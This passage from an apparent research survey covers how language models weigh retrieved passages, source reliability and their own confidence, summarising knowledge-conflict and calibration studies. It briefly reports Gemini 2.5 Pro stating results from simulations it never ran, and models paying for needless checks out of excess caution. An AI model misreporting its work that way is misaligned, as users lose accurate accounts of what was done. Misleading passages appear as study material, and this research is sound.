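| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Unlike the small models, some models are sensitive to a source's stated reliability. Gemma-4-31B distinguished sharply between a poor source and a good one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so to some extent. Qwen3-32B did not respond to the stated accuracy at all, though it has more than ten times as many parameters as the Qwen model in the hint experiments. All four models switched more often for an expert whose accuracy was not stated than for a source said to be right 90% of the time.

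A low figure in the 90% column may mean that a model trusted the source too little. The English questions have up to ten options, and with ten, a 90% reliable source whose mistakes are spread evenly multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by 81. A Bayesian would switch unless the original answer was more than 81 times as probable as the one the source named. The models answered only 43–59% of the questions correctly without a cue, so for many of their correct answers the ratio was probably lower than that. GPT-5.4 may therefore have switched too rarely, and Gemma-4-31B may have been closer to the right response. However, Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure confidence, and they draw no conclusion about which model's trust was appropriate.

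Stated reliability can also apply to a description of the task. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), models predicted numbers from a few examples and a description labeled 90% or 50% reliable in the prompt. For the reference predictor, a stated reliability of 50% cut the description's value from the equivalent of about 35 examples to about 6. No model came within 2 units of the reference's prediction in more than 24% of its replies. But models were told only that the mean was "unknown" if the description was wrong, so more than one answer could be defensible.

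### When later evidence contradicts the source

A source's stated reliability should affect a model's response both when the source makes a claim and when further evidence supports or contradicts it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both steps in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using a coin of unknown bias. A source with a record of 95% or 55% accuracy states the coin's chance of heads, and the model then sees new tosses.

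Their reference assumes that the source is either right, with probability r, or uninformative. If a source with r = 0.95 puts the chance of heads at 75%, the reference predicts 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 74%. With r = 0.55, it predicts 64%. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses land heads, the probability that the 95% source was right falls to about 1%, and the prediction falls to 28%. If 12 land heads instead, the probability that the 55% source was right rises to 82%.

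Qwen3-32B was the only one of six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, that both discounted the less reliable source from the start and dropped that source's claim more readily when the tosses contradicted it. When the stated chance of heads rose by 10 points, its estimate rose by 9.9 points for the 95% source and 8.2 for the 55% source. The reference would give 9.5 and 5.5, so Qwen3-32B discounted the 55% source too little. Gemma-3-12B discounted the unreliable source at first but did not drop its claim when the tosses contradicted it. Qwen3-8B did not discount the source at first but did drop its claim after contradictory tosses. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. These results are for questions about the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. The three smallest models behaved differently when asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

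### First-hand and reported information

Ordinary language signals reliability without numbers. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it, before and after reading one more sentence. That sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but an added sentence about a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

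First-hand information moved the estimates in the right direction in all 15 model set-ups, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of the 15, hearsay moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less than first-hand information did. For gpt-6.1-sol, first-hand information moved the estimates by 25.3 points, and hearsay moved them 5.4 points less.

Part of this reduction came from hearsay making more estimates move in the opposite direction, whereas a Bayesian discount for an unreliable report would move a belief less far in the same direction. Such reversals rose from 9.2% to 11.7% of cases for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B. In OLMo-2, hearsay cut the effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 and left the effect of undermining ones unchanged. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move a reader, so Jhang makes no claim about how far the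 estimates should move.

### Coherence with Bayes' rule

Other experiments leave out the fallible source and test whether models follow Bayes' rule at all. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's updates with those implied by its own probabilities. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the speaker says they prefer reading social observers. The researchers divided the probability the model gave this remark if the speaker favoured Austen by the probability it gave if the speaker favoured Shakespeare. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of Austen should change by the logarithm of this ratio. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes.

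The coefficient was positive in every model. It rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906) and with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. It was 0.66 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B, for example. But a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. The slope of observed on expected moves, which should be 1, was below 1 in every model, including 0.38 in the smaller Llama and 0.46 in the larger. All the models were pre-trained without instruction tuning, and none had more than 15 billion parameters.

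A later study, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), measured how far models' probabilities were from the correct ones. It used invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret a result. Without written reasoning, all five models tested violated Bayes' rule substantially. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian who also chose the experiments. These errors are compatible with a rising coherence coefficient, because updates can correlate better with the correct ones and still be the wrong size.

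Reasoning closed most of the gap. Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian throughout the simpler worlds, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetical. In harder worlds, where the calculation needs simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could execute Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian.

The small models in the hint experiments failed even though they also reasoned before answering. Their size is one likely explanation. Another is that the protein task gives every number in the prompt, so the model only has to recognize a textbook problem and calculate. In the hint experiments, the prompt gives no prior, so the model must combine the hint's stated accuracy with its own uncertainty about the answer, without being told to calculate. Most uses of search are more like the hint experiments.

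### Learning reliability from a track record

A real search engine seldom comes with an accuracy figure, so a model has to judge its reliability in some other way.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributed answers to named sources without saying how reliable they were, so the models had to rely on what they already knew about the sources. According to Jhang's summary, the models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources at close to chance, and a source's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. One of the prompts instructed the model to update more for more reliable sources, which can help only if the model can already tell which sources are more reliable.

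Models can make some use of a source's track record when it is included in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work in which models adjusted their trust in other agents according to past interactions. However, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found that identifying the source with the better record and relying on it are separate abilities, since some systems that were equally good at identifying it differed greatly in how much the record influenced their final choice. The paper also found that ranking two unequal records, noticing that two records are equal and recovering the exact frequencies are different skills.

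How the record is presented also matters. In the coin experiments, Li, Wu and colleagues gave models 64 tosses, either as a written-out sequence or as a count of heads and tails. They then measured how far further tosses moved the model's estimate, and from this worked out how many new tosses the original estimate was worth. Both forms should be worth 64. Across nine open models, the sequence was worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the count between 9 and 151, and models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, both forms were worth 58 to 67. A tool's history of successes and failures has the same structure as a series of coin tosses, so a model might well trust a tool to a different degree depending on whether it sees a list of past results or a summary of them.

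*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) reports the most complete test of learning from experience. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner over three decisions. At each decision, the model can rely on the partner, pay to check the work, help, or take over, and it sees the feedback that choice reveals. The rules and costs are explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best choice after every possible history. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three decisions in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

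Most of the weaker models responded to evidence. In 36 pairs of histories that differed only in the evidence or in how it arose, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash always changed or kept their decision as they should have, but Claude Sonnet 5 made the best choice in both histories in only 86% of pairs. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Claude adjusted in the right direction but were too cautious both times, choosing the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

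The same caution led the models to buy unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios where not checking was best, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 and Gemini in 26. One check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Across all models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks would have had no value even if free.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that a Bayesian would infer from the partner's record. This corrected some errors and introduced new ones. A model that is told how reliable its partner is can still rely on the partner too much or too little, because the model must also account for how bad a mistake would be and whether a check could change its decision.

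## Whether confidence predicts resistance to a wrong passage

A model should give up a doubtful answer more readily than a confident one, even if it can only guess how reliable a page is. This follows from the earlier rule that, with two possible answers, a model switches when the page's reliability r is greater than its own confidence p. The rule also holds for questions with many possible answers if the model's remaining probability and the source's errors are each spread evenly over the same alternatives.

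Knowledge-conflict experiments test whether models behave this way. The experimenter first asks a question without a document and records the answer, often with a measure of confidence. The question is then repeated with a passage that supports a different answer, to see whether the model keeps its original answer, adopts the one in the passage or gives a third. The most informative cases are those where the original answer is right and the passage is wrong. A good experiment also includes cases where the original answer is wrong and the passage is right, because a model that ignored every document would never adopt a wrong answer from one.

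The wording of a wrong passage strongly affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two early experiments with opposite results. In one, researchers replaced a name in an existing passage, and models ignored the altered document about 47% of the time. In the other, models followed fluent passages written to support the wrong answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the rest of the altered passage, which still fits the original name and so makes the false one look out of place.

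### False values in real documents

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) made the first systematic comparison of a model's closed-book confidence with its reliance on a passage. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages on drug dosages, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, then changed the answer in each page by controlled amounts. They multiplied most numerical answers by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places at three levels, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

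The first three numeric columns cover questions where the model was right and the passage was wrong. The last column covers questions where only the passage was right.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the wrong one from the passage | Gave another answer | Accepted a right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
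| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

All of these models are now several generations old. Claude Opus adopted a wrong passage's answer about half as often as GPT-4o, but the two accepted right passages equally often. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling wrong passages from right ones, not just less likely to accept passages of either kind.

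Implausible passages are easier for a model to resist. The models were less likely to accept a passage's value the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o's closed-book answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine in agitated adults was 20 mg, and the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted passages that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

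The three models that exposed token probabilities also relied less on the passage when they were more confident in their closed-book answer, as measured by its probability. This held on all six sets of questions, though the effect was weaker than one might hope. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a model was 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage when the probability of its closed-book answer was 10 points higher.

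An ideal reasoner's reliance on the passage would fall much more steeply as p rose. If all the passages seemed equally reliable, its reliance would drop from 100% to zero as p passed r. If some seemed more reliable than others, its reliance would fall more gradually but still get close to zero as p approached 1. Even the steepest measured slope lowers reliance by only 45 points over the whole range of p.

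The slope may be shallow partly because of how confidence was measured. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions and 63% of the Olympic records questions correctly, yet its average token probability was 0.47 on the first set and 0.50 on the second. When nearly equal scores go with such different accuracy, reliance will look only loosely related to the score, even in a model that has a good internal estimate of whether its answers are correct.

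Wu and colleagues also tried using token probabilities to choose between the two answers. Their first method generates an answer with the passage and one without it, and returns whichever has the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on cases in which the passage or the closed-book answer was right. However, answers given with a passage nearly always have very high token probabilities, so the comparison is biased towards the passage. The second method compares each answer's percentile among answers of the same kind. Suppose the closed-book answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70% of closed-book answers, and the answer with the passage has 0.97, higher than only 40% of answers given with a passage. The first method would return the answer with the passage, and the second would return the closed-book answer.

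The second method raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.4% and cut its errors from wrong passages by about two thirds. It also made GPT-4o reject right passages about four times as often as before, and Llama-3 about nine times as often. Most of the passages in *ClashEval* are wrong, so any shift towards closed-book answers looks good there. But replacing GPT-4o's answers with closed-book answers at random, until it rejected right passages as often as it did under the second method, gave only 57.5% accuracy. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answer to trust that GPT-4o had not used on its own. Wu and colleagues call the second method "calibrated", but it only puts the two sets of scores on a common scale and does not make either match the model's accuracy.

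### Famous facts and obscure ones

Newer models are no more resistant by default. Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The study used the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for confidence, assuming that models know popular subjects better. The false evidence was a single flat assertion, such as that David Nutter directed *Supercock*, an obscure film actually directed by Gus Trikonis.

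In one condition, the prompt gave the assertion and then the question. In another, the conversation already contained the question and the model's closed-book answer when the user wrote that a new source disagreed and gave the assertion. The table shows how often each model followed the false assertion for the least and most popular thirds of the subjects.

| Model | Assertion alone, obscure | Assertion alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous |
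|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the assertion came alone, the fact's popularity made almost no difference, except in Llama. After the model had given its own answer, popularity mattered a good deal in four of the five models. DeepSeek's figures are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies in this condition.

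So a model may have the knowledge it needs to resist the assertion but not use it until something prompts it to. In the second condition, the model might have been more careful because its own answer was in the conversation or because the user announced a disagreement. In a third condition, the user only reminded the model of its answer in the same message as the assertion, and GPT-5.5 followed the assertion 98.2% of the time.

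That third condition also tests this more directly than popularity does, because the results are split by whether the model's closed-book answer was right. Llama followed the false assertion on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had answered incorrectly. For the other four models, the difference was under 5 points and not statistically significant. A calibrated model is more confident, on average, when it is right, so some difference should have appeared if these four models had been using their confidence.

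A further experiment suggests that models resist false evidence much better when they first write down what they know. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) built a benchmark called GRACE from Wikidata, a public database of facts. GRACE presents each question with the correct facts, with the crucial fact missing, with a false fact in its place, or with both the true and the false fact. On questions that the models could answer correctly alone, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time when the false fact replaced the true one, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%. The models did not repeat the falsehood in all the other cases. Llama gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time and no answer to most of the remaining questions. When the models also had notes they had written beforehand on what they already knew, Qwen was right 67.0% of the time and Llama 32.2%.

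Popularity is at best a rough substitute for confidence, and other substitutes work differently on different facts. Jeripity Venkata cites results from DynamicQA, an earlier dataset that includes facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. In those results, a model's resistance to the passage had a correlation of −0.27 with whether the fact changes over time, −0.10 with popularity, and 0.003, effectively zero, with semantic entropy.

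In DynamicQA, semantic entropy did not predict which answers the model would keep after reading a contrary passage. This is surprising because semantic entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. To compute it, researchers sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. It is near zero if the model keeps giving the same answer in different words, and high if the answers conflict. It is a more refined form of the agreement measure from the first section.

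### Answers that never vary

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found the same problem even at maximum confidence. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 of 30 samples. Measured by agreement across its samples, the model was 100% confident in each answer and perfectly calibrated on the set. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when they showed it a conversation in which several other AI agents gave the same wrong answer.

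This figure overstates the effect of a single wrong passage, because a unanimous group exerts more pressure than one bad document. The main experiment also tested single passages, presented as coming from sources such as a friend, a blog or an academic paper. Some attached true facts about the right answer to a wrong one. Others gave true facts about the wrong answer without presenting it as the answer to the question. For example, if the right answer was Newton, the passage might describe Leibniz.

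The main experiment asked what separates sturdy answers from fragile ones when all of them are perfectly consistent. The proposal was to look at related knowledge. For each fact, the researchers wrote about eight neighbouring questions on things that someone familiar with the subject would know. They then calculated

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of samples in which the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for the m neighbours. Suppose a model always gets the original question and six of its eight neighbours right, and gets the other two right half the time. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5)^(1/8), or about 0.84. A model that has memorized only the one fact would score much lower.

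The table gives accuracy after a single misleading passage for the answers with the lowest and highest 35% of scores. Before the passage, accuracy was at least 99% in every group.

| Model | Lowest-scoring 35% | Highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Related knowledge predicts resistance among answers with the same agreement score, but the difference is only 8 to 10 points. This difference may not come from the structure of the model's knowledge, because facts with high related-knowledge scores were also easier and more popular, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, against about 4 for facts with low scores. The related-knowledge score could therefore be measuring much the same thing as Wikipedia page views.

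Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. With a single passage, it increased the accuracy loss among Qwen3-30B's highest-scoring answers from 14.6% to 33.9%. Asking the model to reconsider after it answered reduced the loss to 9.8%.

A model can follow a misleading passage without becoming less confident. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) examined questions that models answered correctly without context and incorrectly with misleading context. Qwen2.5-7B was more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one false result at the top of the search results made the accuracy of frontier agents collapse, while their stated confidence remained high.

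### Why confidence signals predict differently

Token probability predicted resistance to some extent in *ClashEval*, but semantic entropy did not predict it in *DynamicQA*. The experiments also used different models and questions, so the choice of signal may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, there are good reasons to expect the two signals to behave differently.

One reason is that agreement between samples can be close to its maximum for almost every answer, right or wrong. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) compared several confidence signals on classification tasks, measuring agreement across 15 samples per question. On a test of inference from scientific sentences, the agreement measure gave Qwen3 8B an expected calibration error and a Brier score of 0.401 each. A model that was 100% confident in every answer and got 40% of them wrong would score about 0.4 on both.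 Agreement that is nearly always 1 can't rank the answers, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The token probabilities were also close to 1, and their calibration error was nearly as bad at 0.386. But small differences between them still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64.

A second reason is that a confidence score is measured on a prompt without the wrong passage, while resistance depends on how the model answers once the passage is added. A model can give an answer a very high probability on the first prompt and still switch to a different answer when the passage states one. Repeated sampling shows only how much the answer varies on the same prompt, not how much contrary evidence it would take to change it.

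Jawad and Caragea measure that more directly. After the model answers, their method, CaliDist, adds a misleading remark in favour of each of the other options, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. It then calculates two quantities:

- μ, the share of these distractions that change the answer, with each change weighted by the model's confidence in its new answer
- δ, the difference between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction

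The reliability score (1 − μ)/(δ + ε) combines μ and δ, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. The method scales this score and passes it through a curve fitted on 200 questions with known answers. It then multiplies the original confidence by the result.

Answers that the model kept despite the distractions were usually right. When μ was 0.2 or less, accuracy was often above 80–90%, and it fell sharply as μ rose. On the four datasets where *CaliDist* reports AUROC for Qwen3 8B, the adjusted confidence scored 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.70 for token probability and 0.51 to 0.53 for agreement. Within a single model, then, knowing the answer is linked to resisting pressure to change it, though the model's ordinary confidence captures only part of that link.

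Another signal is the size of the change that a passage causes in a model's predictions, which can reveal that the passage and the model conflict but not which is right. A decoding method called AdaCAD measures this change as a distance between the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the passage. The distance is zero when the probabilities are identical, and the greater it is, the further AdaCAD pushes the answer towards the passage. Pham Van and Tran point out that the distance is symmetric, so it has the same value whether the passage or the model is the one that is wrong.

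Their data support this. With false facts in the prompt, the average distance in Llama-3.1-8B was nearly the same for questions the model could answer correctly alone (0.375) as for the others (0.367). On the questions it could answer alone, the model was wrong 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it. The correction in *ClashEval* avoided this problem because it compared the model's confidence in each of the two answers, which favours one of them.

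### Does a better-calibrated model weight evidence better?

The experiments so far compare different answers from the same model. A buyer choosing between models, or a developer trying to improve one, would want to know whether models with lower calibration error also handle wrong passages better. Answering this properly requires measuring both properties in the same set of models and correlating them. A search found no study that does this.

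*ClashEval* contains enough data for a rough check on three models. The gap between average closed-book confidence and accuracy is a lower bound on expected calibration error.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Took the wrong passage's answer | Kept its right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 46.7% | 20.8 points | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 34.4% | 22.9 points | 62.6% | 23.7% |
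| Llama-3 | 73.2% | 22.8% | 50.4 points | 52.9% | 20.8% |

Llama-3, the most overconfident of the three models, was the most resistant by one measure and the least resistant by the other. It took the passage's wrong answer least often, but it also kept its own right answer least often. It frequently gave a third answer instead. Three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and these three also differ in general ability. The most accurate model was both the best calibrated and the most likely to keep a right answer, perhaps only because it knew more.

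Li and colleagues measured something close to both properties in four models, although their evidence was incomplete rather than false. They computed the correlation between changes in a model's confidence and changes in its success rate as it received more evidence. This correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 for the models' original confidence. On questions from medical licensing exams, the model with the smallest squared error also had the highest correlation, but this pattern did not appear on hospital cases or on questions that required combining several paragraphs. These differences between models are weak evidence because each model had its own success rates to predict, which is why Li and colleagues compare methods only within a model.

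Their comparison of methods is more informative. Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, fits a curve that converts a model's raw confidence into a more accurate probability. It reduced the squared error of the models' confidence in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by about a third on average. But confidence followed the evidence only slightly better than before. The average correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.36 to 0.39, and it fell in three of the 12 combinations.

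*CaliDist* shows even more clearly that calibration can improve without making a model harder to mislead. Its method reduced Llama-3.1 8B's average calibration error from 0.152 to between 0.041 and 0.045, depending on the type of distraction, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.206 to between 0.028 and 0.041. The method leaves every answer unchanged, so both models remained exactly as easy to mislead as before.

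Bihani and Rayz (2024) argue in *The Reliability Paradox* that good calibration can accompany worse reasoning. They trained five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks and concluded that the better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts. Shortcuts are superficial cues, such as a question mark or a word that happens to be common in one category. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if a word that strongly influenced it was also among those most closely associated with the predicted label in the data.

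Lower calibration error clearly goes with more shortcut-based predictions on one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. BERT had the lowest calibration error, 0.11, and the highest share of shortcut-based predictions, 67%, while DeBERTa had an error of 0.22 and a share of 54%. But on a task of sorting questions by type, BERT had by far the highest calibration error, 0.39, and again the highest share of shortcut-based predictions. Across the five models, calibration error correlates negatively with that share on three tasks, as claimed, and positively on four. On the eighth, all five models have the same error. With only five models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these is.

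Bihani and Rayz base their claim mainly on a different figure, the ratio of a model's score on the task to its share of shortcuts. A model can have a lower ratio just because it does worse at the task, so the ratio does not isolate reliance on shortcuts. Their models also classified short texts and never received a retrieved document. Their work does illustrate why a well-calibrated model may not reason soundly. A shortcut that usually works on the test data produces confidence that is justified on those data, but the shortcut may fail on other data.

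Some evidence also suggests that the two properties can improve together. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, which check messages for unsafe content, to give the same verdict when someone rewords a message. This reduced their calibration error by up to 40%, although the training did not target calibration. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, does not make verdicts more consistent, because it changes a guard model's probabilities without changing any verdict at the 50% threshold. Ignoring changes of wording is simpler than weighing a false claim, so the training result is only weak evidence about retrieval.

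### When following the passage is the task

A serious objection to treating the results on wrong passages as failures is that people often supply a document because they want an answer based on it. They may want to know what a particular contract says about termination, not what contracts generally say, or want an answer based on this morning's news instead of last year's. The standard prompt in *ClashEval* included the instruction "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question," so a model that repeated a false dosage from the passage was arguably following instructions.

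Instructions have a very large effect on how much a model relies on the passage. Wu and colleagues also tried a looser prompt that asked GPT-4 to use reasonable judgment based on its own knowledge. The model then followed the passage less often, and its reliance fell more steeply as its closed-book probability rose. The prompt is therefore part of the reason that confidence only weakly predicts resistance.

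Jeripity Venkata found an even stronger effect with 100 questions and two instructions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false assertion every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 50.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. Gemini had followed almost every assertion in the earlier conditions, so it evidently could resist them but did not do so by default.

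The objection is less convincing when models fail to follow their instructions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took questions with more than one defensible answer and found out which answer each model believed. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible alternative was that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one was that a dance party did.

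When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. A single false sentence had much less effect on GPT-5.5 under a similar instruction, but the plausible passages given to GPT-5.2 were real documents that supported a defensible answer. Models also gave passages too little weight. When Sun and colleagues told them to use only the passage, all six models did worse if it contradicted their beliefs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. Contradictions had little effect only when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage.

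Many users fall between these extremes. They want the right answer, and they supply a search result because it will probably help. The best response for them depends on how often such results are right, which an experiment made up mostly of false passages does not measure. If nearly every page a search engine returns is correct, it may be reasonable for a model to occasionally abandon a right answer because of a false page if following the pages also corrects many wrong answers.

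Pham Van and Tran make this argument precise. Give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Let π be the share of passages that are right. A system that follows a fixed rule, without regard to π, has an average score of

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its average score when the passage is right and S(0) its score when it is wrong. As π varies, this traces a straight line. The best possible score for someone who knows π is a curve that is never below any of these lines, and it touches each line only where that rule happens to be the best one available.

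GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the *ClashEval* questions correctly without a document, so always ignoring the passage would score 2 × 0.467 − 1, or about −0.07. Always copying the passage would score 2π − 1, where π is the share of passages that are right. Copying is therefore better whenever π is above 0.467, and at π = 0.9 it would score 0.8.

When Pham Van and Tran reran *ClashEval*, 89% of the documents were false. On a scale from −100 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored −9.5 with a method that ignores the document and answers from memory, and about −40 with the usual method of answering from the document. The memory-only method also declined to answer 62% of the questions, and it would have done badly if most of the documents had been accurate.

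Neither rule uses the model's confidence in its answer to each question. As in the earlier example with the two halves, a well-calibrated system that knew π could do better than both rules by keeping its closed-book answer only when that answer was more likely to be right than the passage. Most of the models in these experiments showed only a weak tendency to do this unless prompted to, and no prompt included how many of the passages were right.

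## Retrieved documents of differing credibility

A search usually returns several documents, which may contradict one another. Each document's publisher is one clue to which is right. Under Bayes' rule, this clue should affect the answer to the extent that it indicates how often each source is right.

### Preferences for kinds of publisher

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used fictional facts to isolate the effect of the publisher. They made 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables by changing one detail at a time in descriptions of invented subjects, such as people, buildings and events. For example, one table might give a woman's birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. Thirteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters then chose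 between the two values, without reasoning first.

Preference for a source is measured by how far the attribution shifts a model's probabilities. If a model gives the 1986 date 50% without sources, and 60% when a civil registry supports it and a newspaper supports the other date, its preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders because many models favour the first or second table regardless of content.

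All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. These preferences varied in size. Gemma-3-4B preferred government to no source by 29.6 points, but to a social media user by only 3.4.

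This ordering seems sensible for facts such as birth dates. But the sources had no track record, so the experiment can't show whether the preferences were too strong or too weak. Schuster and colleagues take no position on the correct ranking, because they think no single ranking holds in every context. Models' stated preferences also don't always match their behaviour. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model said it trusted one source more but favoured the other when answering questions.

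Repetition overrode these preferences. In one test, a government agency supported one value and a social media user supported the other, but the user's table appeared twice. The second copy shifted the probabilities by 30.0 points on average, and all 13 models then favoured the user. In another test, two users supported the same value, but their names appeared together above a single table. This shifted the probabilities by only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government. Under Bayes' rule, only a second independent source should add evidence, but the models responded far more to a second copy from the same source. Exact copies are the simplest case of double counting documents that share an origin.

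An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with repeated tables as it had originally answered them without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in comparisons between a government table and an unsourced one, and preserved 72.5% of the model's preference for the government source. The training makes a model consistent with its earlier preferences, whether or not those were right.

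Models that can identify the source with the better track record do not always rely on it. *What Counts as Evidence?* tested this with two sources that disagreed, one right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The experimenters then swapped the two records. If nothing else favours either side, a Bayesian always follows the better record, so the swap would change how often it sides with a given source by 100 percentage points.

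| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Prompting can increase the effect in some models. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect from 1.0 to 64.4 points.

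### Fact-checking with conflicting web pages

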